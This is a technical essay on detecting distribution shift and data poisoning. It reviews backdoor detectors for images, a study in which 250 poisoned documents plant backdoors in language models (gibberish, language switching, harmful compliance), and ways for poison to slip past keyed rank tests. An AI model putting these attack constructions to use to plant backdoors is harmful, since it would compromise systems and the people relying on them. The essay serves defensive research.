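With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a new camera setting raises the average brightness of the images by 0.01 standard deviations. If brightness is normally distributed, this creates a KS gap of 0.004. With 10,000 images per sample, the alarm threshold is 0.019, and the test will usually miss the change. With a million images per sample, the threshold is 0.0019, and the test will almost certainly raise an alarm for the same change.

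KS can also raise false alarms on features that often have exactly the same value. In the particle data of Grossi and colleagues, jets with few particles probably had zeros in the empty places, and the researchers limited their analysis to 30 particles per jet partly because some features had become very narrow. If a feature is exactly zero in 30% of records and a software update changes these zeros to 0.0001, the distribution functions differ by 0.3. KS would detect this trivial change from a few dozen records.

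Large and obvious shifts can be harmless too. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides, by putting the views from 0 to 175 degrees in the trusted sample and the rest in the incoming one. Their tests clearly detected the difference, but a classifier trained on the trusted views was just as accurate on the others.

A developer cannot tell from a p-value which changes in the data matter. In the retinal data, a shift to women alone was the hardest change to detect, but it would not have changed the grading software's sensitivity, which was 0.66 for both women and men (the software found 66% of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist). Sensitivity was 0.82 among patients with other eye diseases and 0.58 among the rest, so a change in the share of patients with other eye diseases would make the software look better or worse than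 it had during validation. Across ethnic groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) built a test that takes the model into account. They call a shift in the inputs harmful if it may weaken the model's ability to generalize. Many models are designed to ignore certain changes, such as a change in an object's position in an image, and a useful test should ignore them too.

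Ginsberg and colleagues train new classifiers to agree with the existing model on its training data but disagree with it on the incoming points. Each disagreement has a weight of only 1/(m + 1) in the training objective, so disagreeing on all m incoming points counts for less than agreeing on one more training point. The new classifiers can't easily disagree if the training data largely determine the right answers for the incoming points, so easy disagreement means that the existing model's predictions on those points have little support. Ginsberg and colleagues also train a second group of classifiers to disagree on held-out trusted points, and the test raises an alarm if disagreement is significantly higher on the incoming points. The developer doesn't need labels for the incoming data but has to train several models for each delivery.

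Rabanser and colleagues suggest a simpler check after an alarm. The developer trains a classifier to separate incoming from trusted points, picks the points the classifier most confidently labels "incoming", and has people label them correctly. If the existing model does badly on these points, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were points in the sample, which would be 10 to 100 labels for a delivery of 10,000 images.

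Both methods measure harm by an existing model's performance on the new data. A developer who plans to train on the delivery must also consider what the next model would learn from it. Images with a backdoor trigger and a false label could seriously harm that model even if they are too small a share of the delivery to affect the existing model's overall accuracy.

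## Experiments on poisoned data

Tests that detect shifts can miss poison, because an attacker can do serious damage by changing a small fraction of the dataset. Yang and colleagues ran several successful backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with only 500 poisoned images among 50,000. They gave detectors that needed clean images 30 per class, or 300 in total. In a KS test on the same data, the poison could create a gap of at most 0.01, while the 5% alarm threshold with 300 trusted images is about 0.079. Testing each class separately doesn't help, because even if all 500 poisoned images carry the same label and make up about a tenth of that class, the threshold with 30 trusted images rises to 0.25.

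Several detectors still found more than 90% of the poisoned images. They score every image and flag the suspicious ones, rather than testing whether the delivery differs from the trusted sample.

### Why successful detectors score single points

Most of these detectors start by training an ordinary classifier on the suspect data. If the data contain a backdoor, the classifier will probably learn it. A small patch changes only a few pixels, but a network that relies on the patch to choose a label must produce a strong signal for it in its later layers. The numbers in such a layer, called the image's internal representation, can therefore separate poisoned images from clean ones much better than the pixels can.

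Scoring single points also avoids averaging the poison with the clean data. Suppose the poisoned images are centered five standard deviations from the clean ones along some direction. A threshold at three standard deviations catches 98% of them and flags 0.13% of the clean images, whether the poison fraction is 10% or 0.01%. A comparison of means along the same direction must detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations at 10% poison and 0.0005 at 0.01%, and the sample size it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the poison fraction. The poison fraction still affects a point-level detector that has to find the direction from the delivered data.

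The clean images in the delivered dataset serve much of the same purpose as the trusted sample in a two-sample test, because thousands of them show how a class normally varies. The poisoned images can then stand out as a group. The detector may need few trusted images, if any, just enough to model normal variation roughly and set a threshold.

### Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018. For each class, the developer subtracts the average representation from every image's representation and finds the direction v in which the results vary most, called the leading singular direction. Each image then gets the score

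$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where r_i is its representation and r̄ the class average. The developer removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and trains a new model on the rest.

This works because shifted points add variance along the direction of the shift. If a share η of the class is shifted by a distance Δ, that variance grows by η(1 − η)Δ². With η = 10%, Δ = 5 and a clean variance of 1, it rises to 3.25. If no other direction has a larger variance, v points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. The score is one-dimensional because it uses only the projection onto v. But finding v requires the covariances of all the features, whereas a sliced test draws its directions at random.

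The method fails when clean images vary more in some other direction. If background brightness has a variance of 4, v aligns with brightness, and unusually bright or dark images get the highest scores. SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase, Weihao Kong, Raghav Somani and Sewoong Oh introduced in 2021, corrects for this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean images have variance 1 in every direction. The variance along brightness falls from 4 to 1, while the variance along the poison direction stays at 3.25. An ordinary covariance estimate includes the poison, so whitening with it would also reduce the 3.25 to 1. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which limits the influence of a minority of outliers.

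SPECTRE then computes the score

$$s_i = \frac{\tilde r_i^{\top} Q\,\tilde r_i}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right),$$

where r̃_i is the whitened representation, Σ̃ the covariance matrix of all the whitened representations, ‖Σ̃‖ its largest variance in any direction and I the identity matrix. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared distance from the centre. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the leading direction. With α = 4, the leading direction counts about 55 times as much as a direction with variance 1, but other directions with excess variance also contribute. SPECTRE thus uses the joint structure of the features for both the whitening and the score.

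SCAn, which Di Tang, XiaoFeng Wang, Haixu Tang and Kehuan Zhang introduced in 2021, looks for two groups within a class. It treats each representation as a class average plus random variation, and assumes that this variation has the same covariance matrix S in every class. For each class, a likelihood ratio compares a model with one group around a single mean to a model with two groups around separate means. If the groups contain n₁ and n₂ images and have means μ₁ and μ₂, twice the logarithm of the ratio is

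$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top} S^{-1} (\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

SCAn's statistic has the same form as Hotelling's T², but SCAn doesn't know in advance which images belong to which group, so it has to search for the best split. Even a clean class can split into two fairly different groups, such as aeroplanes in the air and on the ground, so SCAn suspects a class only if its value is far above the median for all classes. The covariance matrix makes the test multidimensional, but once SCAn has found the two means, it assigns each image to a group by projecting it onto a single direction, S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

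### Results without clean reference images

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE don't need trusted images. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested spectral signatures and 11 other existing defences on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for spectral signatures when all ten classes are the same size. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags.

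| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (adds a fixed pattern) | 93.1% | 5.6% |
| Blend (mixes in a second picture) | 91.8% | 4.9% |
| WaNet (slightly warps the image) | 59.6% | 8.8% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Against Narcissus, spectral signatures did little better than picking images at random. In this clean-label attack, the attacker optimizes the trigger to resemble typical features of the target class. The trigger probably moves an image's representation deeper into its own class, so it adds little variance in any new direction. Every attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images, so a weak attack does not explain the failure. The results table lists no poison fractions, so the rates are hard to compare with those from other studies.

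The good results against simple triggers also depend on equal class sizes. When one class was twice as large as each of the other nine, the true positive rate against BadNets fell from 93.1% to 55.6%. When it was 200 times as large, the rate fell to 0.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to computing statistics over whole classes or datasets. The large class dominates these statistics, and the small classes contribute mostly noise.

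Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE after giving it the target class and the number of poisoned images, neither of which a developer would know. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 86% of the poisoned images across 12 attacks. The average fell to about 66% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

Small classes probably explain much of this drop. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. When BadNets poisons 5% of the dataset, the target class contains 2,500 poisoned images and about 475 clean ones, so 84% of the class is poisoned. A robust estimate that tolerates a minority of outliers may then treat the poisoned images as normal.

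The reported rates fit this explanation. In that setting, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the poison and flagged 0.9% of all clean images. These rates amount to about 2,070 poisoned images and 430 clean ones, so SPECTRE flagged about 90% of the clean images in the target class. Picking 2,500 images from the class at random would have caught 84% of the poison. On Tiny ImageNet with 1% BadNets poison, SPECTRE's rates of 50.8% and 0.5% correspond to flagging half of the poisoned images and essentially every clean image in the target class.

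### Results with clean reference images

The table shows average true and false positive rates from the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which covers 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets, with poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%. FLARE looks for features that separate the poison in several layers of the network. Beatrix examines products of activations, which capture relationships between features. Confusion training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, which makes normal images hard to learn but leaves the backdoor easy.

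| Detector | Clean images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE, with advantages | 0 | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| FLARE | 0 | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | 30 | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 30 | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | 30 | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
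| SCR | 30 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCAn's averages combine two very different outcomes. In 13 of the 30 settings, it failed to identify the poisoned class, which counts as catching nothing. In the other 17, it identified the class, caught at least 90% of the poison and flagged almost no clean images. Its weak step is therefore identifying the poisoned class. SCAn missed the class on all three datasets under TaCT, an attack that Tang and his co-authors introduced in the same paper as SCAn. This suggests that the result depends on details of the set-up, possibly including the small number of clean images.

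SCR, the method proposed by Yang and colleagues, caught at least 98% of the poison in every setting. Like SCAn, it first decides which classes to suspect and then scores the images in them along a single direction. Without the first step, SCR still caught nearly all the poison but flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. When the researchers subtracted the class average instead of each image's individual reconstruction from clean references, the true positive rate fell to 44% on Tiny ImageNet.

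SCR flagged no class in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. A developer could use the first step to check a delivered dataset as a whole, but three datasets are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. A method that raises an alarm on half of all clean datasets would raise none on three such datasets one time in eight. The comparison across classes also assumes that the attack has a single target class.

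After the researchers removed the flagged images and trained again, triggers worked on less than 1% of images. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left the triggers' success rates at 60% to 94%.

RPP, proposed by Lin and colleagues, measures how stable a model's prediction for each image is under random noise. After a first model is trained on the suspect data, RPP adds random noise to an image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three values. This score is usually lower for a poisoned image because the trigger dominates the prediction. With 100 clean calibration images, RPP flags an image if its score is no higher than the sixth-lowest calibration score.

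This is a rank test in which the incoming sample is a single image. If the calibration images and the clean incoming images are interchangeable, the false positive rate should average 6/101, or about 5.9%. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP caught 98.5% of the BadNets poison with a false positive rate of 5.9%. It caught 96.1% of the Narcissus poison but also flagged 19.6% of the clean images, more than three times the expected rate. One possible reason is that the first model had trained on the incoming images but not on the calibration images. Networks are often more confident about images they have trained on, so clean incoming images could get lower scores. A two-sample test on such a model's representations could raise false alarms for the same reason.

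RPP was more robust to unequal class sizes than spectral signatures. When one class was 200 times as large as the others, RPP still detected 83.3% of the BadNets poison and 56.7% of the Narcissus poison.

SCR and RPP each did well in comparisons run by the researchers who proposed them, but the results of such comparisons can differ greatly. For example, both groups tested confusion training on CIFAR-10 against Adap-Blend, an attack that makes poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. Lin and colleagues found that confusion training caught 86.7% of the poison, whereas Yang and colleagues, using a 1% poison rate, found that it caught none.

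*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reported more than 3,000 new experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up, and selected defences did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks. Over 73% of the defences in the literature had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Defences that work before training made up less than 5%. Researchers almost never reported running time or memory use, which makes it hard to compare these detectors with a two-sample test on those measures.

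### Backdoors from 250 documents

The image experiments measure the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data, but a fixed number of documents may be a better measure for language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest had far more clean data than the smallest. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

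Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. This taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the generated text is less predictable, and considered a rise of 50 enough to show clear damage. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed on any model with 100.

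The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and totaled 420,000. If clean documents have the same average length, the poisoned fraction of documents equals the poisoned fraction of tokens. The table applies the earlier formula for comparing means at 80% power, for a feature that differs by three standard deviations between poisoned and clean documents.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
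|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poison fraction | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in the training set | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Documents needed per sample | 1.4 billion | 670 billion |

For the largest model, the test would need more than 4,000 times as many documents as the training set contains. The KS test could not detect the poison either, because the poison can move a distribution function by at most 0.0000016, while the alarm threshold with 155 million documents per sample is about 0.00015, nearly 100 times as large.

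Larger datasets make the problem worse. If k of n incoming documents are poisoned and the trusted sample is equally large, a comparison of means needs the poisoned documents to differ from clean ones by at least

$$\frac{2.8\sqrt{2n}}{k} \approx \frac{3.96\sqrt{n}}{k}$$

standard deviations. With 250 poisoned documents, that is 42 standard deviations for the smallest model's training set and 197 for the largest model's. The attacker needs about the same number of documents in both cases.

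Testing the data in smaller batches can help if the poisoned documents arrive together. If one source supplies 10,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, the poison fraction is 2.5%, and the comparison of means needs only about 2,800 documents per sample. The developer would also need trusted documents from a similar source, or ordinary differences between sources would cause false alarms. Splitting the data doesn't help if the poison is spread evenly over the whole training set. At most 250 of 15,500 batches would contain any poison, while a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 775 false alarms.

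Filtering documents individually could still work. Suppose a score for random text flags all 250 poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged documents would eliminate the poison along with 155,000 of the 155 million clean documents. But comparing the number of flagged documents with that in an equally large trusted sample wouldn't reveal the attack, because chance alone gives the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of about 560, more than twice the 250 extra documents.

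Long runs of random tokens are unusually easy for such a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison fractions between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The poison for this attack could be ordinary text in two languages, which a filter for gibberish would probably miss.

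They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise every language model. Anthropic points out that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

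### The missing comparison of two-sample tests

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) ask whether someone has poisoned a data source that was once clean, which is close to the question a two-sample test addresses. They assume that clean data are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability. Permutation tests rely on the same assumption. They prove that effective poisoning leaves a statistically detectable trace, and that an algorithm with a practical running time can recognize it more often than guessing would. This is consistent with the enormous sample sizes above, because a test can do better than guessing and still have very little power.

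The Conformal Separability Test performed about as well as the best earlier method cited in its paper. On a dataset of traffic signs, it missed 1.2% more of the poison, but its false positive rate was 0.4% lower. On CIFAR images, both error rates were slightly lower.

None of these studies compares a rank test with a multidimensional two-sample test on the same poisoned data. Cheng and colleagues applied a keyed Mann–Whitney test to synthetic poison, while the studies of SCR and RPP compared methods that score images individually. The experiments on shifted data don't substitute for that comparison, because they used larger changes and their features came from models that had not learned a backdoor.

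Theory suggests roughly what a direct comparison might find. Suppose the representation has 512 independent features with variance 1, and poison makes up 10% of a class and lies five standard deviations from the clean images. The class mean then shifts by 0.5. If the whole shift is in one feature, coordinate-wise comparisons of means need about 180 images of that class in each sample. If the shift is spread evenly over all 512 features, they need about 5,500, more than a CIFAR-10 class contains. MMD needs about 670 in either case. These figures don't include a correction for testing several classes. They suggest that MMD on learned representations could detect this attack, but would need over 20 times as many trusted images per class as SCR used.

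To test this, researchers would have to train the network on one part of the delivery and run the two-sample tests on the rest, so that neither the incoming nor the trusted test images had been used in training. They would also need attacks that spread the poison over the features in different ways, including one like that of Mohus and colleagues, which changes only how the features relate to each other.

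## A keyed Mann–Whitney test and its experiment

An attacker who knows which test the developer will run can design poisoned data that passes it. *Keyed Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defence based on a secret key, a random choice that the developer hides from the data supplier. The key selects a transformation, which the developer applies to both samples before running an ordinary one-dimensional test. The attacker may know the whole procedure except the key. Cheng and colleagues tried the idea on the Mann–Whitney test, which only detects differences that move P(X < Y) away from 1/2.

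### Two values that pass the test

Suppose the trusted values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker delivers a sample in which half of the values are −q and the other half are q. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

$$P(X<Y) = \tfrac12\,\Phi(-q) + \tfrac12\,\Phi(q) = \tfrac12,$$

because Φ(−q) = 1 − Φ(q). This holds for every q, although the two distributions look nothing alike. In an example with a million points, Cheng and colleagues got p = 0.99.

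A p-value that high is itself a little odd, since p-values from clean data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is high because the attacker splits the incoming sample exactly in half between −q and q. At q = 3, nearly every trusted value lies between these two values and so exceeds exactly half of the incoming sample. Only the 0.27% of trusted values beyond ±3 can move the test's z-score away from 0. The z-score therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 1 for clean data, and p exceeds 0.9 about 95% of the time. If the attacker instead chose each value by flipping a coin, the numbers of −3s and 3s would be slightly unequal, and the test would raise an alarm at the 5% level about 11% of the time, however large the samples.

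### Secret polynomials

The keyed version of the test has four steps:

1. The developer draws ℓ random polynomials and keeps them secret.
2. The developer applies each polynomial to every trusted and every incoming value.
3. For each polynomial, a Mann–Whitney test compares the transformed samples and gives a p-value.
4. Stouffer's method combines the ℓ p-values into one by converting them to z-scores and adding these up.

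In the third step, the Mann–Whitney test can count the pairs in either direction. Cheng and colleagues take the smaller of the two counts, so the z-score is never positive, and the developer has to double its tail probability to get a valid two-sided p-value.

The polynomial x² shows why this can work. Squaring turns both −q and q into q², so the attacker's values no longer balance each other. A squared trusted value is smaller than q² with probability P(|X| < q) = 2Φ(q) − 1, which is 0.997 at q = 3. The table gives this probability for several q, with the approximate alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test on the squares of 50 trusted and 50 incoming values.

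| q | P(X² < q²) | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.954 | over 99% |
| 1 | 0.683 | 86% |
| 0.674 | 0.500 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 54% |

Squaring fails at q ≈ 0.674 because half of all standard normal values lie within 0.674 of zero. The squared test therefore has the same blind spot as the original test, and more data wouldn't help. An attacker who knew that the developer squares the data would choose this q.

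Other polynomials can detect this poison. With q = 0.674, x² + x maps the two incoming values to 1.13 and −0.22. A transformed trusted value lies below 1.13 with probability 0.703 and below −0.22 with probability 0.122, so P(X < Y) after the transformation is their average, 0.41. Detecting this difference from 0.5 with 80% power takes about 170 points per sample.

Odd polynomials such as x³ − x, which contain only odd powers of x, never detect the two-point attack. They satisfy p(−x) = −p(x), so both transformed samples remain symmetric around zero and P(X < Y) stays at 1/2. If each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the degree is at most 4, one polynomial in nine has no even powers of x apart from a constant. A set of nine therefore contains, on average, one polynomial that cannot detect this attack, but the chance that all nine are of this kind is less than one in 100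 million.

### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested their construction on synthetic data, with 50 points per sample and q set to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. They used nine polynomials of degree at most 4 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They present the results as plots and conclude that a secret key stops an attacker from passing off a significantly tampered dataset as clean. *Nonparametric Keyed Hypothesis Tests Machine Learning Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes the same defence in similar terms, and its abstract mentions no new experiment.

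The calculations above make the positive result plausible, at least for q = 3 and q = 2, where squaring alone is almost certain to expose the poison. But the attack exploits a weakness specific to Mann–Whitney, which the KS test avoids without a key. At q = 3, half of the incoming values lie at or below −3, compared with 0.1% of the trusted ones, a gap of almost 0.5. With 50 points per sample, KS raises an alarm at a gap of 0.28. By a rough calculation, it would detect the attack more than 90% of the time for every q in the table, including 0.674. So the experiment shows that keying can repair Mann–Whitney, but not that a keyed Mann–Whitney test is better than an unkeyed test that lacks this weakness.

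The attack is also much cruder than a realistic one, because the attacker replaces the entire delivery. If instead a share ε of the incoming values is split between −3 and 3 and the rest are clean, P(X < Y) after squaring is 0.5 + 0.497ε. With 50 points per sample, the test reaches 80% power only when ε is about a third. For the same power, it needs about 530 points per sample at 10% poison and about 53,000 at 1%, because the required sample size grows as 1/ε² even when keying removes a blind spot.

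The units of the data also matter. The experiment used values centred on zero, where ranking by x² gives a very different order from ranking by x. But suppose a feature is the number of links in an email, and every email has at least one. Then every polynomial of degree 1 to 4 with coefficients −1, 0 or 1 either preserves or reverses the order of the values, so every key gives exactly the ordinary Mann–Whitney test. A developer can avoid this by first subtracting the mean of the trusted data and dividing by its standard deviation.

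### How much the key hides

With coefficients restricted to −1, 0 and 1, there are 3⁵ = 243 polynomials of degree at most 4. Many of them lead to the same test:

- The constant term shifts all values by the same amount and leaves the ranks alone, so only 81 choices matter.
- One of the 81 is zero everywhere and makes all values equal, which leaves 80.
- Reversing a polynomial's sign reverses the ranks, and a two-sided test ignores the direction. That leaves 40.
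- One of the 40 is x itself, which is the test without a key, so there are 39 keyed alternatives.

Only 33 of these 39 tests differ from one another and from the original. The cubics x³, x³ + x, x³ + x² + x and x³ − x² + x increase everywhere, so they rank the data exactly as x does. The polynomials x², x⁴ and x⁴ + x² all rank values by their distance from zero, so they give the same test.

Poison that passes all 33 tests, and the original one, will pass any selection from them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess which nine of the 39 polynomials were chosen from about 212 million possible sets.

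Each test adds an equation that the attacker must satisfy. An attacker could put a quarter of the poison values at −3, a quarter at 3, and split the rest evenly between −0.0034 and 0.0034. This poison is symmetric, so it passes the original test and the test with any odd polynomial. It also passes with x², because P(X < Y) is 0.9973 for the outer values and 0.0027 for the inner ones, which average to 1/2. The polynomial x² + x would still detect it, with P(X < Y) = 0.66, so the attacker would have to adjust the values or their proportions again.

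In general, a transformed sample passes a test if the average of a particular function over the incoming values is 1/2. The clean distribution meets this condition for all 34 tests, and by Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, some distribution with at most 35 distinct values does too. An attacker who knows the clean distribution can find such a distribution by linear programming and then look for the most harmful one. This poison would keep P(X < Y) at 1/2 for every possible key.

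The developer gains little here from keeping the choice of tests secret. Running all 33 tests takes less than four times as long as running nine, and a developer who runs them all has no selection to keep secret.

A key is more useful when it selects from a much larger family. Suppose it selects a secret interval, and the transformation gives 1 for values inside the interval and 0 for values outside. Counting ties as one half, the Mann–Whitney probability becomes

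$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big),$$

where P(A) and Q(A) are the shares of trusted and incoming values in the interval A. If the endpoints can be any real numbers, the only distribution that passes for every key is the clean one. The attacker can no longer prepare for every test in advance, although any particular set of nine intervals may still miss a small cluster of poison. Polynomials with real-valued coefficients and higher degrees would also enlarge the family.

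### Nine p-values from the same data

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, z = Φ⁻¹(p), so that p = 0.05 becomes −1.645 and p = 0.5 becomes 0. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-values are independent, the sum of ℓ z-scores is normal with mean 0 and variance ℓ. The combined score should therefore be

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\Phi^{-1}(p_i),$$

and the developer raises an alarm at the 5% level if Z is below −1.645.

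The formula printed by Cheng and colleagues divides by ℓ instead of √ℓ, although they correctly give the variance of the sum as ℓ. This is probably a misprint. If someone implemented it with nine independent tests, the score's standard deviation would be 1/3 instead of 1, so a threshold of −1.645 would correspond to −4.93 on the correct scale. The false alarm rate would be about 1 in 2.5 million instead of 1 in 20, and the test would miss a lot of poison.

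Using the correct divisor exposes a second problem. The p-values aren't independent, because all nine tests use the same 100 points. If the incoming sample contains several unusually large values, the tests using x², x⁴ and x² + x will all tend to give small p-values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Stouffer's method in theory requires independent tests. They point to other methods for dependent tests, but note that these assume a known joint distribution and require numerical approximation. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, also describe Stouffer's method as designed mainly for independent p-values, and note that tests computed from one dataset are often dependent.

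If every pair of z-scores has correlation ρ, the variance of Z is 1 + (ℓ − 1)ρ instead of 1. With nine z-scores and ρ = 0.5 the variance is 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24. Treating the z-scores as jointly normal, the false alarm rate at a nominal 5% is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.645}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 0.23.$$

A developer would refuse almost a quarter of clean deliveries. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the developer would refuse 11%. The rate also rises with the number of polynomials, reaching 41% with a hundred of them at ρ = 0.5. In the simulations in *Stable combination tests* (2021), Stouffer's method also rejects too often under dependence, and the excess grows as the dependence gets stronger.

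The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since the real correlations depend on the key. On normal data, x² and x⁴ always give the same z-score, so their correlation is 1. For x² and x² + x, numerical integration gives a correlation of about 0.6 between the signed Mann–Whitney z-scores. Converting to two-sided p-values weakens this correlation but doesn't remove it. The excess false alarms matter for the experiment because a high alarm rate on poisoned samples is only convincing if the same procedure rarely raises an alarm on clean ones.

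The misprinted formula happens to offer some protection here, because dividing by ℓ gives the plain average of the z-scores. The average of standard normal variables can't have a variance above 1, however they are correlated. Loper, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved that this average never gives too many false alarms if the z-scores are jointly normal and the p-value is set to 1 whenever the average isn't negative. Two-sided Mann–Whitney tests don't quite meet the normality condition, because dropping the direction of each result changes the joint distribution. Using the average also loses a great deal of power when the tests are only weakly dependent.

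### When high p-values cancel low ones

An attacker could exploit another weakness in Stouffer's method. A p-value of 0.99 becomes a z-score of +2.33 and exactly cancels a p-value of 0.01. Poison with a carefully balanced split gives p-values close to 1 in the tests it was built to pass, as in the example with a million points.

Suppose the poison gives p = 0.99 in six of the nine tests and p = 0.001 in the other three. The z-scores add up to 6 × 2.33 − 3 × 3.09 = 4.7. Dividing by √9 gives Z = 1.6 and a combined p-value of 0.94, so the developer accepts the delivery. A Bonferroni correction would instead multiply the smallest p-value by nine, and the result of 0.009 would clearly raise an alarm.

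*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) notes that p-values can also be combined by doubling their average, which, like Bonferroni, is valid under any dependence. This rule would miss the attack, because the average here is 0.66. If the developer draws the polynomials independently from the same family, the p-values are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes combination rules that use exchangeability to improve on those for arbitrary dependence.

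Other methods estimate the dependence and correct for it. *Combine and Conquer* presents one by Joachim Hartung, from 1999, that replaces the divisor in Stouffer's method. With equal weights, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \Phi^{-1}(p_i)}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\ell + \rho\,\ell^2}}.$$

For nine tests with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is √45 ≈ 6.7 instead of 3, which brings the false alarm rate back to 5% for jointly normal z-scores. But the developer has to know ρ, and a single value can't describe every pair when some polynomials give identical tests and others give almost unrelated ones.

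Morton Brown's 1975 correction applies to Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values instead of z-scores. In simulations with two correlated tests, *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) found that Fisher's method raised too many false alarms and that Brown's correction restored the intended rate. *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020) found that a generalized version of the correction was accurate at the 5% level, but at a level of 2.5 in a million it gave at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms in more than a quarter of the settings. This matters for a developer who screens thousands of deliveries and wants very few false alarms.

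### Permuting the sample labels

A permutation test avoids modeling the dependence. The developer draws the polynomials once and keeps them fixed, runs the nine tests, and combines the results into a single statistic. The developer then shuffles the labels "trusted" and "incoming" among the original points, reruns all nine tests, and combines the results in the same way.

Fixed transformations don't affect the validity of a permutation test, so the false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level even with 50 points per sample. Each shuffle assigns the same labels in all nine tests, so it reproduces their dependence. Shuffling the labels separately for each polynomial would destroy this dependence and bring back the excess false alarms. The developer has to choose the polynomials without looking at how well they separate the two samples.

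A small example shows the effect, with four values in each sample:

- trusted: −4, −1, 2, 3
- incoming: −8, −7, 6, 9

Each trusted value is larger than two incoming values and smaller than the other two, so the ordinary Mann–Whitney test gives p = 1. After squaring, all trusted values are smaller than all incoming ones. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight points "trusted", only the real labelling and its reverse separate the groups completely, so the test on the squared values gives p = 2/70 = 0.029.

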